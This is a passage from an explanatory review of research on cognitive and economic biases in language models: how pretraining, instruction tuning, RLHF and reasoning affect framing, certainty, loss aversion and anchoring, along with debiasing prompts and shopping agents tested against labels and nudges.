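GPT-4 had a stronger decoy effect than DaVinci-003 and a weaker certainty effect. When the prompt included one example to show the format, GPT-4 scored 0.38 for decoys that favoured the expensive product and 0.20 for certainty, while DaVinci-003 scored 0.00 and 0.43. OpenAI used RLHF on GPT-4 too, but it never released the base model, so nobody outside the company can say what the tuning changed.

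A low score for a base model is also ambiguous, because a model that doesn't treat the prompt as a question can't show a bias in answering it. The team therefore put a few unrelated choices before the test question, such as whether to pick a white or a black shirt, to teach the format without hinting at an answer. The certainty score of the base Mistral then rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 that Mistral-Instruct scored without examples. The base model evidently already had the bias, and tuning may have done little more than get it to answer the question. This doesn't explain all the results, since the other base models still scored low with examples, and Mistral-Instruct's score also rose with them.

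### Tuning can make choices more orderly

Tuning made the choices of small models from 2024 and 2025 easier to describe with a utility function, the opposite of what we would expect if it made models generally more irrational. Wang and colleagues fitted about ten kinds of utility function to each model's choices between pairs of lotteries, then checked how well the best one predicted choices not used in the fitting. Random guessing would be right half the time.

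| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.1% |

This result is compatible with those on the certainty effect. The lotteries were all worded similarly and offered only gains, so a model could follow a simple utility function here and still change its choice when someone described a gain as a loss. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-3.5, which chose consistently until they reworded the prices.

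Wang and colleagues also conclude that RLHF-tuned models fit utility functions worse than instruction-tuned models. That conclusion seems to rest on the last two models in the table, which are a poor test of RLHF. One specializes in mathematics. The other is a small model trained to imitate a larger reasoning model, and it could write at most 50 tokens (roughly 40 words) per answer, which left it almost no room to reason. The appendix also describes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the two models that fit best, as trained to align with human preferences.

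Tuning had a smaller effect on how much risk the models accepted. On a 13-question survey that financial planners use, where higher scores mean more risk tolerance, Llama scored 27.8 before tuning and 25.6 after, and Qwen went from 26.9 to 22.7. The tuned versions were much easier to steer. When the prompt asked for an aggressive investor, the base Llama scored 31.2 and the tuned one 42.2. When it asked for a cautious investor, they scored 21.4 and 14.7. This responsiveness is useful if the user is the one who states the attitude to risk.

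### What the base model already contains

The shirt result suggests that tuning may reveal biases from pretraining, the stage in which a base model learns to predict text. If so, models with the same base should have similar biases whatever instructions they learn from afterwards. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by training two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They trained every combination with three random seeds, which set chance details such as the order of the examples. They then scored the 12 tuned models on 32 biases, including framing, anchoring and loss aversion.

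The 32 scores give each model a profile, and the distance between two profiles shows how differently the models are biased. Models with the same base were on average 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base. Models with the same instruction data were only about 4% closer. A standard measure of how well groups separate, the silhouette score, compares each model's average distance to its own group (a) with its average distance to the other group (b):

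silhouette = (b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

The score for how well the groups separated, out of a perfect 1, averaged 0.104 when the researchers grouped models by base model and 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data. The base model mattered more, but both scores are low, so it explains only part of a model's bias profile. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on the same two instruction datasets also grouped by base model.

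OLMo shows that tuning does not always strengthen human biases. Its certainty score fell from 0.00 to −0.13 after its original tuning, so it became slightly less likely to choose a prize once that prize was certain. On the two tests where the families had differed, most of the swapped versions built on OLMo still had negative scores, and most built on T5 still had positive ones. Tuning did strengthen other biases in OLMo. Its score on one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, rose from 0.00 to 0.53.

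The difference in biases between OLMo and T5 may not come from pretraining alone, because the models also differ in size and internal design. To save money, the team trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The resulting profiles, averaged over seeds, correlated only moderately with those of the original tuned models, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Most importantly, *Planted in Pretraining* covers instruction tuning of small models, so it doesn't show whether RLHF would have changed the profiles more.

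### Copying a bias from a text that calls it a mistake

Base models learn from text that includes decades of research on human bias, and they could pick up biases from that research. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) looked for this kind of copying in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. They offered the models coin flips that would either win $6 or lose an amount between $2 and about $10, and estimated each model's loss multiplier from the bets it turned down.

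In some runs, the model first read the abstract of a scientific review. One review put the average human multiplier at 1.96 and described the extra weight on losses as disproportionate. After reading that abstract, GPT-4o had an average multiplier of 1.79, compared with 1.09 when it read nothing. An agent with a multiplier of 1.79 turns down a coin flip that wins $6 or loses $4, even though the bet gains $1 on average. After a different abstract, which reported hardly any loss aversion in people, GPT-4o's multiplier was 1.04. The corresponding figures for Qwen were 1.17 and 1.05. When GPT-4o read the full papers instead, the effect was somewhat smaller but still clear.

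The prompt in this experiment told the models to answer using only the information provided, so they may have taken the paper as a guide to how they should choose. Two other experiments are more convincing because they asked the models for their own choices without that restriction. In one, the prompt described an invented study in which people either avoided losses or sought gains. Qwen's average multiplier was 1.74 when the people in the study avoided losses and about 0.93 when they sought gains. GPT-4o's multiplier shifted in the same direction, but by less. Changing the number of participants in the invented study from 10,583 to 43 made almost no difference.

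In the other experiment, the prompt introduced two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and reported that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. That preference is not evidence that people like Tenits more, since anyone would take the larger sum. But this information still made both models more willing to accept a sure payment in Tenits than the same payment in Tanas. The effect weakened when the sure payment was worth half as much as the alternative.

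This copying happened within a single prompt, and learning from billions of pages may work differently. But the experiments show how models could pick up human biases without raters. They also suggest that cleaning up training data would be difficult, because even a text that correctly describes a bias as an error can spread it.

### Newer and larger models

Bini and colleagues tested twelve models from four companies. The table shows how the shares of rational and human-like answers changed, in percentage points, adjusted for differences between the companies' models.

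| Comparison | Preferences, rational | Preferences, human-like | Beliefs, rational | Beliefs, human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer large models against older ones | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Large models against smaller ones of the same generation | −33 | +22 | +24 | −16 |

All of these changes except the +22 are statistically significant. For example, Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, and Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten belief questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten.

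The drop of 23 points is a rough estimate. Its standard error is about 12 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no drop to a drop of 46 points. The estimate also depends on only six questions, which are a small sample of economic choices, and on the researchers' strict rule for which answers count as rational.

The difference between large and small models also appeared in two tasks closer to finance. In one, models forecast the next value of a random series from a chart. The large models estimated fairly accurately how much each value depended on the one before, while the smaller models overestimated it, as people do. In the other, models decided how much to invest after seeing charts of share prices. The larger models generally gave more weight to visually striking price movements, which also influence human investors.

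Bini and colleagues conjecture that RLHF partly explains the trend in preferences, suggesting that advanced, large models rely on it more heavily. But they list RLHF for all twelve models, including the oldest, and don't measure how much each model received. Newer models also differed in many other ways. Llama 3, for instance, was trained on roughly eight times as much text as Llama 2. Comparing models by size doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF either, because the paper doesn't show that large models received more human feedback than small ones of the same generation.

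The results on beliefs also fit the conjecture poorly. People make mistakes about probability as readily as they make inconsistent choices, so if raters pass on their errors, newer models should have become more human on both kinds of question. Instead, they improved on beliefs, which Bini and colleagues attribute partly to more data and computing power. RLHF could still be part of the explanation, because a rater can look up the right answer to the Linda problem but not whether to take a sure $500. Feedback might then correct errors about probability while reinforcing human tastes about risk. That is a reasonable guess, but testing it would require the ratings.

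### What a decisive experiment would compare

A good test would start with one base model whose training data is public, such as OLMo, and give it ordinary instruction tuning. Researchers would then make three sets of copies and put each through the same amount of RLHF with different ratings:

- One set would learn from the ratings of ordinary people, including ratings of answers about gambles, prices and savings.
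- Another would learn from the same ratings with all the economic questions removed.
- The last would learn from ratings in which the economic questions had corrected labels, so that the preferred answer never changed with the wording.

Each set would need several random seeds, since chance alone changes bias scores noticeably. The researchers would measure every copy before and after RLHF on new matched pairs of problems, with a few neutral examples first so that a model's grasp of the format couldn't pass for bias. The effect of the raters' own biases would be

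bias score after human ratings − bias score after corrected ratings.

Subtracting one from the other removes the general effects of RLHF, such as better instruction following. If the copies trained without economic ratings were as biased as those trained on human economic ratings, raters' views on gambles and prices could not be the main cause. If all three sets of copies were about as biased after RLHF as before, the biases would have to come from pretraining or instruction tuning.

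The raters should also make the same economic choices themselves, in a separate session. This would show whether they have the biases and whether they prefer answers that match their own choices. It would also test the prediction that RLHF strengthens a bias most on problems where more than half of the raters switch sides.

Horter and colleagues used another language model to estimate which ratings reflected a bias and gave those ratings less weight. When biased ratings outnumbered unbiased ones three to one, this raised the share of unbiased answers from 1.8% to 67.6%. Their raters were simulated and biased by design, so the method still needs to be tested with people who compare real answers about money.

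## What weakens the biases

Training a model to reason step by step weakens several of these biases, most clearly in choices between gambles. Ge and colleagues tested 20 models and 360 Americans on three pairs of gambles that were similar but not identical to the classic ones, which makes memorised answers less likely.

| Option A | Option B | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|
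| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 | $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 | $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 | $0.80 |

In half the questions, these sums were losses. The researchers also swapped the order of the options and asked for the choice alone, the choice with a one-sentence explanation, or the choice with a brief mathematical explanation. Some questions stated the odds, while others listed only 20 or 100 past payoffs. Each model answered each of the resulting 324 questions ten times.

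Ge and colleagues measured how closely the answers correlated with those of a payoff maximiser, who always takes the option with the higher average payoff. A correlation of 1 means a model's preference for an option varies across questions exactly as the payoff maximiser's does. Three reasoning models from 2025, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 0.86 and 1. The conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 all scored below 0.5. The human participants scored 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles where people tend to choose an option with a lower average payoff.

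Neither conversational nor reasoning models closely resembled people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, but its answers had a correlation of only 0.42 with theirs, and the reasoning models resembled people less. The order of the options strongly influenced the conversational models' answers but barely changed those of the reasoning models.

More surprisingly, switching from gains to losses seemed to affect conversational models more than people, though Ge and colleagues' measure explains at least part of this. They counted a chooser as consistent if the choice flipped when wins became losses. Someone who maximises expected payoff does flip, because an 80% chance of $5,000 is better than a certain $3,500 when winning and worse when losing. But the typical person in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments flips in the opposite direction, taking the sure gain and then gambling to avoid the sure loss,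 and would also get a perfect score. Someone who dislikes risk and takes the certain $3,500 both times would score zero on that pair, despite breaking no rule of expected utility. The result is therefore poor evidence that people resist framing better than conversational models do.

### Is mathematical training the cause?

Commercial reasoning models differ from conversational ones in many ways, so Ge and colleagues also compared open models that come in both versions. They fitted a version of prospect theory to each model's choices. One fitted parameter measures how reliably the model picks the option it values more. The model's choices are close to random at 0.01, the lowest value allowed, and almost never vary at 1,000, the highest.

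| Model | Stated odds, gains | Stated odds, losses | Past payoffs, gains | Past payoffs, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,000 | 403 | 7 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 56 | 0.01 | 17 | 2.84 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 726 | 1,000 | 668 | 585 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 215 | 121 | 4.80 | 1.29 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 466 |
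| People | 96 | 0.01 | 7 | 7 |

When the odds were stated, the version trained for mathematical reasoning was much more reliable in all three pairs, and its choices were closer to those of a payoff maximiser. Ge and colleagues conclude that this training is a key difference between the two groups. The exact values deserve little weight because many are at the limits of the allowed range.

The researchers also tested copies of the Olmo models saved after each stage of training. The reasoning version already looked like a payoff maximiser on stated odds after the first stage, in which it learned from worked answers. The later stages, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning on checkable answers, had no systematic effect. Preference optimisation, the stage closest to RLHF, didn't make Olmo's choices more human.

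The researchers therefore suspect that the two versions diverge in the first stage. Their appendix complicates this, because the conversational Olmo started from the reasoning version's first-stage copy. It had already received the mathematical training, and became less reliable when it learned to answer as a chat model. The difference may depend on whether a model still works through the problem before it answers. *Sparks of Rationality* supports this explanation. Models from several families satisfied the basic axioms of expected utility more often when they wrote out their thinking first.

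In the experiment by Ge and colleagues, asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most conversational models somewhat closer to the behaviour of a payoff maximiser, but asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less. The prompt asked for the choice "plus" the explanation, so a model could choose first and justify the choice afterwards.

### Odds that the model has to work out

A shopping agent rarely sees stated odds. It may have only a list of past deliveries to judge whether a courier will deliver on time. Ge and colleagues imitated this with their lists of payoffs, such as 15 payments of $100 and five of $0.

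Every model tested moved away from the payoff maximiser when it had to infer the odds. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models. Most of the open reasoning models also got much worse. In the table above, Qwen2.5-Math's reliability on gains falls from 1,000 to 7. People, by contrast, chose more like a payoff maximiser when they saw past payoffs. This probably explains why the leading reasoning models looked more human on these questions.

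Short histories are also noisy. The true averages of the first pair of gambles differ by 36 cents, but the average of 20 draws is typically off by about $10. Many models chose better with 100 payoffs than with 20. A lack of space for the text is unlikely to cause the poor choices, since even the longer lists take up a tiny part of what these models can read.

The practical remedy is to calculate each option's average before the model compares them. Hayes and colleagues' slot-machine experiments are consistent with this, since asking for an estimate of each payout removed most of the bias.

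### Where more thinking doesn't help

Reasoning has been less effective against anchoring. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compares reasoning models from four families with matched versions that don't reason, and varies how much the reasoning models can think. Its 30 test cases cover six biases. Only anchoring appeared in the same direction as in humans, and four of the other five biases leaned the opposite way in every model. Adding one line to the prompt that made the model state the anchor reduced anchoring on every anchoring question, which no increase in thinking did.

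Framing effects also persisted in some reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, when Zhang and colleagues asked for recommendations. This may be because a model can calculate the value of a gamble with stated odds and payoffs, but has nothing similar to calculate when asked whether someone should take legal action. If so, an agent should be more reliable at comparing two warranties with known prices and failure rates than at deciding whether a warranty is "worth it".

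Reasoning can even make a bad instruction more effective. In *Sparks of Rationality*, the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B began choosing a gamble over a sure amount almost exactly when the gamble's average payout became higher. When the researchers told it to feel fear, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. Even without an emotional prompt, it strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, as people do.

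Clear rules may protect against emotional influence. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) added emotional stories to cases that o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had to decide by set rules. The stories had no detectable effect on outcomes (−1.4 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −9.3 to +6.5). A sad story is a milder intervention than an order to feel afraid, but closer to what a seller might write.

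### Telling the model to be rational

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Bini and colleagues told their twelve models from 2022 to 2024 to "think of yourself as a rational investor" who uses expected utility. In other runs, they asked the models to act as ordinary retail investors. For the three questions about prospect theory, they also tried adding to the rational-investor prompt either a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility or a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper that ended with a warning to avoid the mistakes it described.

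| Addition to the prompt | Compared with | Rational answers | Human-like answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational investor, preference questions | Plain prompt | +4 points | −4 points |
| Rational investor, belief questions | Plain prompt | +3 points | −1 point |
| Retail investor, preference questions | Plain prompt | −4 points | +2 points |
| Four-step procedure | Rational investor alone | −10 points | +9 points |
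| Summary and warning | Rational investor alone | −29 points | +20 points |

The changes in rational answers on belief questions, and those from the four-step procedure, aren't statistically significant at the 5% level. The rational-investor sentence has a real but small benefit, given that the large models gave mostly human-like answers to at least half of the preference questions. With this sentence, models also reported analytical thinking more often (by 11 points) and high confidence more often (by 7 points). These self-reports statistically account for nearly all of the improvement, but they don't show that the models calculated more.

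The four-step procedure may have failed partly because of how the test worked. Models had to apply a utility function to total wealth, with each extra dollar adding less utility, but the question about the $110 bet doesn't give the chooser's wealth. With logarithmic utility, someone with $1,000 should refuse the bet, so a model that assumed $1,000 and followed the steps correctly would get a human-like score. The answer template in the main experiment also put the choice before the short explanation. If Bini and colleagues kept that template, the models had to choose before writing out the steps.

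### Why a warning might backfire

Bini and colleagues attribute the harm from the summary to information overload. In their forecasting task, large models also made more biased forecasts when they were told more about how a series of numbers was generated. But Yechiam and Tarabeih found that models copy loss aversion from papers that call it a bias, so the models may instead be copying the human choices in the summary, which describes them at length and asks the model to avoid them only at the end.

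The warning is also ambiguous because the summary lists both caution about gains and risk-taking to avoid losses as human tendencies. A model that tried to avoid both might gamble for the $1,000 and accept the sure loss of $500, which Bini and colleagues would classify as "other". Some models may have done this, since rational answers fell by about eight points more than human-like answers rose. But this misunderstanding can't explain the 20-point rise in human-like answers.

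Testing three more prompts would help distinguish these explanations: the summary without the warning, the warning without the summary, and an equally long text on an unrelated subject. Overload would be the likelier cause if the unrelated text did as much damage as the summary, and copying would be likelier if the summary did the same damage with or without the warning.

Instructions to avoid bias can reduce some biases and worsen others. In *CogBias* (2026), debiasing instructions raised average accuracy across three models from 17.7% to 24.3% on framing questions. They lowered it from 33.4% to 16.8% on mental accounting, which means treating money differently depending on where it came from or what it is for, and from 42.8% to 21.8% on questions about choosing between money now and money later. Developers who add a general instruction like this to an agent should therefore test its effect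 on each bias separately.

Changing the task may be safer than describing the error. Yechiam and Tarabeih had GPT-4o decide on six similar coin flips together instead of one after another. In this format, reports of human behaviour influenced its answers only when the possible gain and loss were equal, so copying people did not lower its average payoff. An agent could similarly decide on several warranties at once, with their prices and the products' failure rates side by side.

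### Training towards a stated utility function

Developers can also pick a utility function and train a model on the choices that follow from it. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. Their main test was a game in which one player decides whether to cooperate and the other responds after seeing that decision. When moving first, the original GPT-4o cooperated about 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people, and the payoffs barely affected its choice. A prompt describing the agent as purely self-interested didn't make it respond properly to the payoffs.

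The researchers then trained it on 400 worked examples. In one, both players get 81 points if they cooperate and 38 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 34 and the other gets 90. The example assumes that 28% of people return cooperation and 11% cooperate after the first player has refused to. For a self-interested first player, the expected payoffs are

cooperate: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16

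refuse: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72

so cooperating is better. When moving second, the same player should always refuse, because 90 beats 81 and 38 beats 34.

After training, the model always refused when moving second. But it also cooperated every time it moved first, even when its own predictions favored refusing. In one version of the game, it could expect 27.5 points from cooperating and about 50 from refusing, based on those predictions. Lu and colleagues suspect that cooperating was the right first move in too many of the training examples. The model seems to have learned a common answer instead of how to calculate the right one.

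Training GPT-4o to maximise its payoff made it choose worse in a game outside the training data, where it could accept 15 points or reject the offer and get 10. The original model accepted 54% of the time, while the trained version always rejected the offer. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini behaved much more like payoff maximisers across the games without this training.

Training works better when the test resembles the training data. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports training Llama 3.1 8B towards a chosen level of risk aversion in portfolio decisions. The levels estimated from new choices were 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045 and 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001. Wang and colleagues suggest setting such targets by surveying the person or company that will use the model.

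The target doesn't have to be selfish either. Lu and colleagues trained another version to maximise

0.5 × (expected payoff, given how others play) + 0.5 × (expected payoff if everyone played this way)

and it returned cooperation 89% of the time.

A principal who relies on such training needs to test the trained agent on purchases unlike the training examples. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) proposes inferring a model's preferences from both its choices and the probabilities it reports. Choices alone don't show whether a model is cautious or expects things to go wrong.

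### Taking the decision out of the model

An agent's developer can instead let the model gather information and leave the choice to an ordinary program. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026) describes the general form, in which the program receives a set of allowed actions and a utility function, then picks the action with the highest utility. *UtilityMax Prompting* (2026) puts a formal utility function in the prompt and has the model estimate each component, but the model still makes the final choice, so it can depart from the formula.

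*Bellman Language Models* (2026) compares the two arrangements in a simulated coding job with 46 possible states, where the aim is to finish tasks quickly. When the language model chose each move with a quick judgement, a task took 32.96 minutes on average. Reasoning first reduced this to 32.21 minutes. When the model only estimated the probabilities and a program chose the moves, the average was 29.94 minutes. The program did no better with the true probabilities, so the model's slower times came from how it chose moves rather than from its estimates. However, a Claude model wrote the simulated world, and the list of states already contained what the program needed, whereas real purchases are harder to describe so neatly.

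For a simple purchase, the program can be one line of arithmetic. Suppose the woman who wants a frying pan has told her agent that an hour of her time is worth $20. One shop will deliver the pan for $55. Another sells it for $43, but collecting it takes 40 minutes in total and $3 of fuel. The program compares

price + fuel + $20 × hours

for each option. The table adds a laptop with the same $12 saving and the same trip.

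| Item | Delivered | Collected | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frying pan | $55.00 | $43 + $3 + $13.33 = $59.33 | Delivery |
| Laptop | $900.00 | $888 + $3 + $13.33 = $904.33 | Delivery |

Delivery comes out $4.33 ahead both times. The size of the bill can't affect the choice, so the rule removes relative thinking. The user can also set a budget, which the program applies before comparing anything. Her price per hour replaces the model's own, which varied widely in the tests by Cedro and colleagues.

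Bias can still enter through the numbers. If the shop's page says "only 20 minutes away" and the model enters 20 minutes instead of 40, collecting the pan appears to cost $52.67 and the program chooses the trip, as it would for any estimate below 27 minutes. But the woman can see the 20 minutes in the record and correct it, which is much easier than finding an error in a model's general impression of a deal.

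The model may also make the decision before the program runs. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) describes cases where a model writes a program to solve a problem but copies part of the answer into it from earlier reasoning, so the program doesn't compute that part. Developers can reduce this risk by writing the comparison themselves and letting the model fill in only the inputs. They can also change a price and check that the program's choice changes when it should.

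Some preferences are hard to write down. The woman may not know how many dollars a better handle is worth to her, and her answer could depend on how the agent asks. In that case, the agent could narrow the choice to a few pans and let her pick one.

### Is the best average the right target?

Many of these results treat a payoff maximiser as the ideal, but a principal may reasonably dislike risk. The St. Petersburg game, which *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) uses to test models, shows how badly payoff maximisation can go wrong. In a common version, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, and it doubles with every further toss. The average payoff is

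½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

which is infinite. An agent that maximised the average would hand over its principal's entire savings to play. Someone with $1,000 and logarithmic utility would pay about $11.

The objection matters much less for everyday purchases. Suppose a person has $20,000 and logarithmic utility, and faces a 10% chance of losing some amount. The most they should pay to remove the risk is:

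| Possible loss | Average loss | Most they should pay |
|---|---|---|
| $55 | $5.50 | $5.51 |
| $900 | $90 | $92 |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | $1,339 |

Risk aversion of this kind adds one cent to the price worth paying to insure a frying pan, so an agent that buys a $12 warranty against this risk is wasting money. When $10,000 is at stake, it adds a third to the price worth paying for insurance, and an agent that considered only averages would leave its user underinsured.

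The objection also changes what the results of Ge and colleagues mean for users. Any user benefits when an agent chooses the same gamble whatever the order of the options. But choosing an 80% chance of $5,000 over a certain $3,500 is wrong for some users, such as someone with logarithmic utility and less than about $2,300 in savings. *Sparks of Rationality* found that reasoning models maximise expected gains when the prompt doesn't specify a goal, so a cautious user would have to tell such an agent that she is cautious.

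Letting the model decide how cautious to be isn't a good alternative, because its caution may change for reasons unrelated to the user. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) estimates models' risk aversion from the contracts they accept or refuse. Risk aversion fell once a model's balance was negative, much as prospect theory predicts for people who are losing. An agent that behaved this way would take more risks with a user's money after losing some of it, which few users would want.

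A program can account for a user's risk aversion by comparing expected utility instead of expected dollars. This requires rough estimates of how much she owns and how cautious she is. She should provide both before the agent receives any offers, so that a seller's wording can't influence them.

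## Agents that buy

Most experiments that let an agent shop vary labels, ratings, defaults, product order and the effort of searching, because shops control these features. They don't test framing, anchoring or relative thinking. Many of these features are nudges, which steer a choice without removing any option. An agent that responds to a nudge may be biased or may be drawing a sensible inference, and the size of the response alone doesn't show which.

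### Seventeen models in a test shop

ABxLab is software that intercepts a web page before an agent sees it and changes a price, a rating or a line of text. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, the agent started with two product pages from a simulated shop open in separate tabs, and had to add the best product to the cart within ten actions. The products came from the same category, their ratings differed by at most 10 points out of 100, and the more expensive one cost at most 50% more. In a third of the trials neither product had an added label, and in the rest one had a line added under its title, such as "This product is a best seller!"

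The researchers used ten labels on 50 pairs of products and ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models from 2024 and 2025. Thirty people recruited online each made 50 choices between the same products. The table gives the effect of each feature in percentage points. Figures in parentheses aren't statistically significant.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Added label | Viewed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
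| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | (13.4) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | (1.4) | (5.2) |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | (−2.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | (−9.2) |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | (2.9) | (−0.9) | (0.5) | 88.8 |
| People | (5.0) | (9.4) | 9.9 | (4.0) |

These effects would be smaller on the bias score's scale. The study compares the two products within each trial, so an effect of 60 points for a label means the agent bought the labelled product 80% of the time and its rival 20%. If the agent would have split its choices evenly without the label, the label raised the product's share by 30 points, half the reported effect.

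GPT-4.1 Nano has the clearest fault. It bought the first product it saw about 94% of the time, ignoring price and rating. This is a presentation effect and probably also a lack of skill, since Nano was one of the smallest models. The paper also describes the large effects of ratings and prices as biases, but these are harder to criticise, because a user who asks for "the best product" presumably wants a well-rated one, and the cheaper of two similar ones.

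The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. People's responses ranged from 4 to 10 points, but only their response to labels was statistically significant. The paper mentions no reward for choosing well, and participants who clicked at random would show no effect, though having to give brief reasons should have discouraged this. Nine of the 17 models responded less to labels than people did. The largest label effect in the study, 62 points for GPT-4o, comes from a version of the test that people didn't take.

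### Equal ratings, then equal prices

In that version, the researchers chose new pairs with identical ratings and also made the prices identical. An intermediate version equalised only the ratings.

| Model | Lower price, ratings equal | Added label, ratings equal | Added label, ratings and prices equal | Viewed first, ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93.2 | (2.4) | 9.7 | (−12.8) |
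| o3 | 83.3 | 18.7 | 48.4 | (−4.1) |
| GPT-5 | 75.5 | 21.7 | 53.3 | (−5.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 36.8 | 55.8 | −47.4 |
| GPT-4o | 53.1 | 34.4 | 62.1 | −39.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | (20.4) | 43.8 | 55.9 | −23.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | (1.3) | (−2.0) | (0.0) | 92.7 |

Most of the models seem to choose by rating first, then by price if the ratings are equal, and by the label or viewing order if nothing else separates the products. Once the prices were equal, the product that had originally been cheaper lost its advantage, so the agents had been responding to the displayed price and not to some other trait of cheap products. When ratings and prices were equal, viewing order affected 13 of the 17 models, and 12 of those favoured the product they saw second.

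A smaller test of six models, using 20 sets of three products, is consistent with this account. Having the highest rating raised a product's chances of being chosen by 74 to 98 percentage points, while a label raised them by 5 to 25.

The agents also largely ignored how much products differed. In another set of pairs with a wide range of price gaps, being clearly cheaper helped a product, but a larger gap added little. This differs from relative thinking, in which $5 matters less on a $900 laptop than on a $55 pan, because an agent that only checks which price is lower ignores the amount. The same habit with ratings could cost users money, because a small difference in ratings may mean nothing. A sample transcript in the paper includes a $38.99 headset whose 70% rating came from two reviews.

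Some of the ten labels are also more relevant to the purchase than others. A line saying that Wirecutter, a product review site, had made the item its top pick had the most influence, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and the best-seller line. The researchers classify "This product cannot be returned" as negative framing, but it adds a fact about the product, so an agent should respond to it. A free second item also has value, though less for some products than for others. When ratings and prices were equal, the offer's effect was 58 points for consumables such as cheese and 49 for durable goods such as mirrors and video projectors. Few households need a second projector, so the agents were probably responding partly to the wording, but they lost nothing by accepting the offer when both products cost the same.

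### Preferences that work like switches

In these tests the user had stated no preference. The researchers then gave six of the models a sentence about the user's preferences. If the user was described as distrusting experts' recommendations, the effect of expert labels nearly disappeared and occasionally reversed. Agents told that the user valued such recommendations highly almost always bought the labelled product, and price and rating hardly mattered. Sentences about budgets and ratings had much the same effect, and the project's website describes such preferences as acting "almost like hard rules".

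This partly helps users, because one sentence can protect them from a type of label they distrust. Such a sentence seems to work more reliably than the general instructions to be rational or unbiased that other researchers have tried. But most people don't mean their preferences as absolute rules. Someone who says she is on a tight budget might still pay $1 more for a pan that is much less likely to warp. An agent that treats the budget as a rule would buy the cheaper pan, more predictably than if she had said nothing. She could avoid this by saying how much more she would pay for a better rating, such as up to $5 for ten extra points, although ABxLab's profiles didn't include such instructions.

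### Hidden prizes and ready-made choices

It is hard to say which of two real headphones a user should have bought. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, avoided this problem with a game that has a known best strategy. The player sees a table in which each column is a basket and each row is a type of prize, with some types worth more than others. The contents are hidden. The player can pay, usually 2 points, to uncover a cell, and eventually picks a basket:

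score = total value of the prizes in the chosen basket − points spent on uncovering cells

Choosing at random earns about 150 points on average, and the best strategy about 184. The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and compared them with people who had played the same game in an earlier study. There were four kinds of nudge:

- **Default.** The game offers a ready-made basket at the start, which the player can accept or decline. It is the basket with the most prizes, ignoring their values, so it is often a good choice.
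- **Suggestion.** The game recommends a random basket, either at the start or after the player has made a provisional choice, and uncovers one of its valuable cells for free.
- **Highlighting.** Cells in one randomly chosen row cost 1 point to uncover, while all others cost 3.
- **Helpful start.** Six cells are already uncovered, in some rounds the ones that a model of human decision-making predicts will help most.

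The table compares people with the models that Cherep and colleagues singled out as responding differently.

| Response | People | Models that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the default basket | 88% | 94–100% |
| Accepted a late suggestion | 25% | 42–77%, or as low as 7% |
| Looked first in the cheap row when another row was worth more | 57% | 83–100% |

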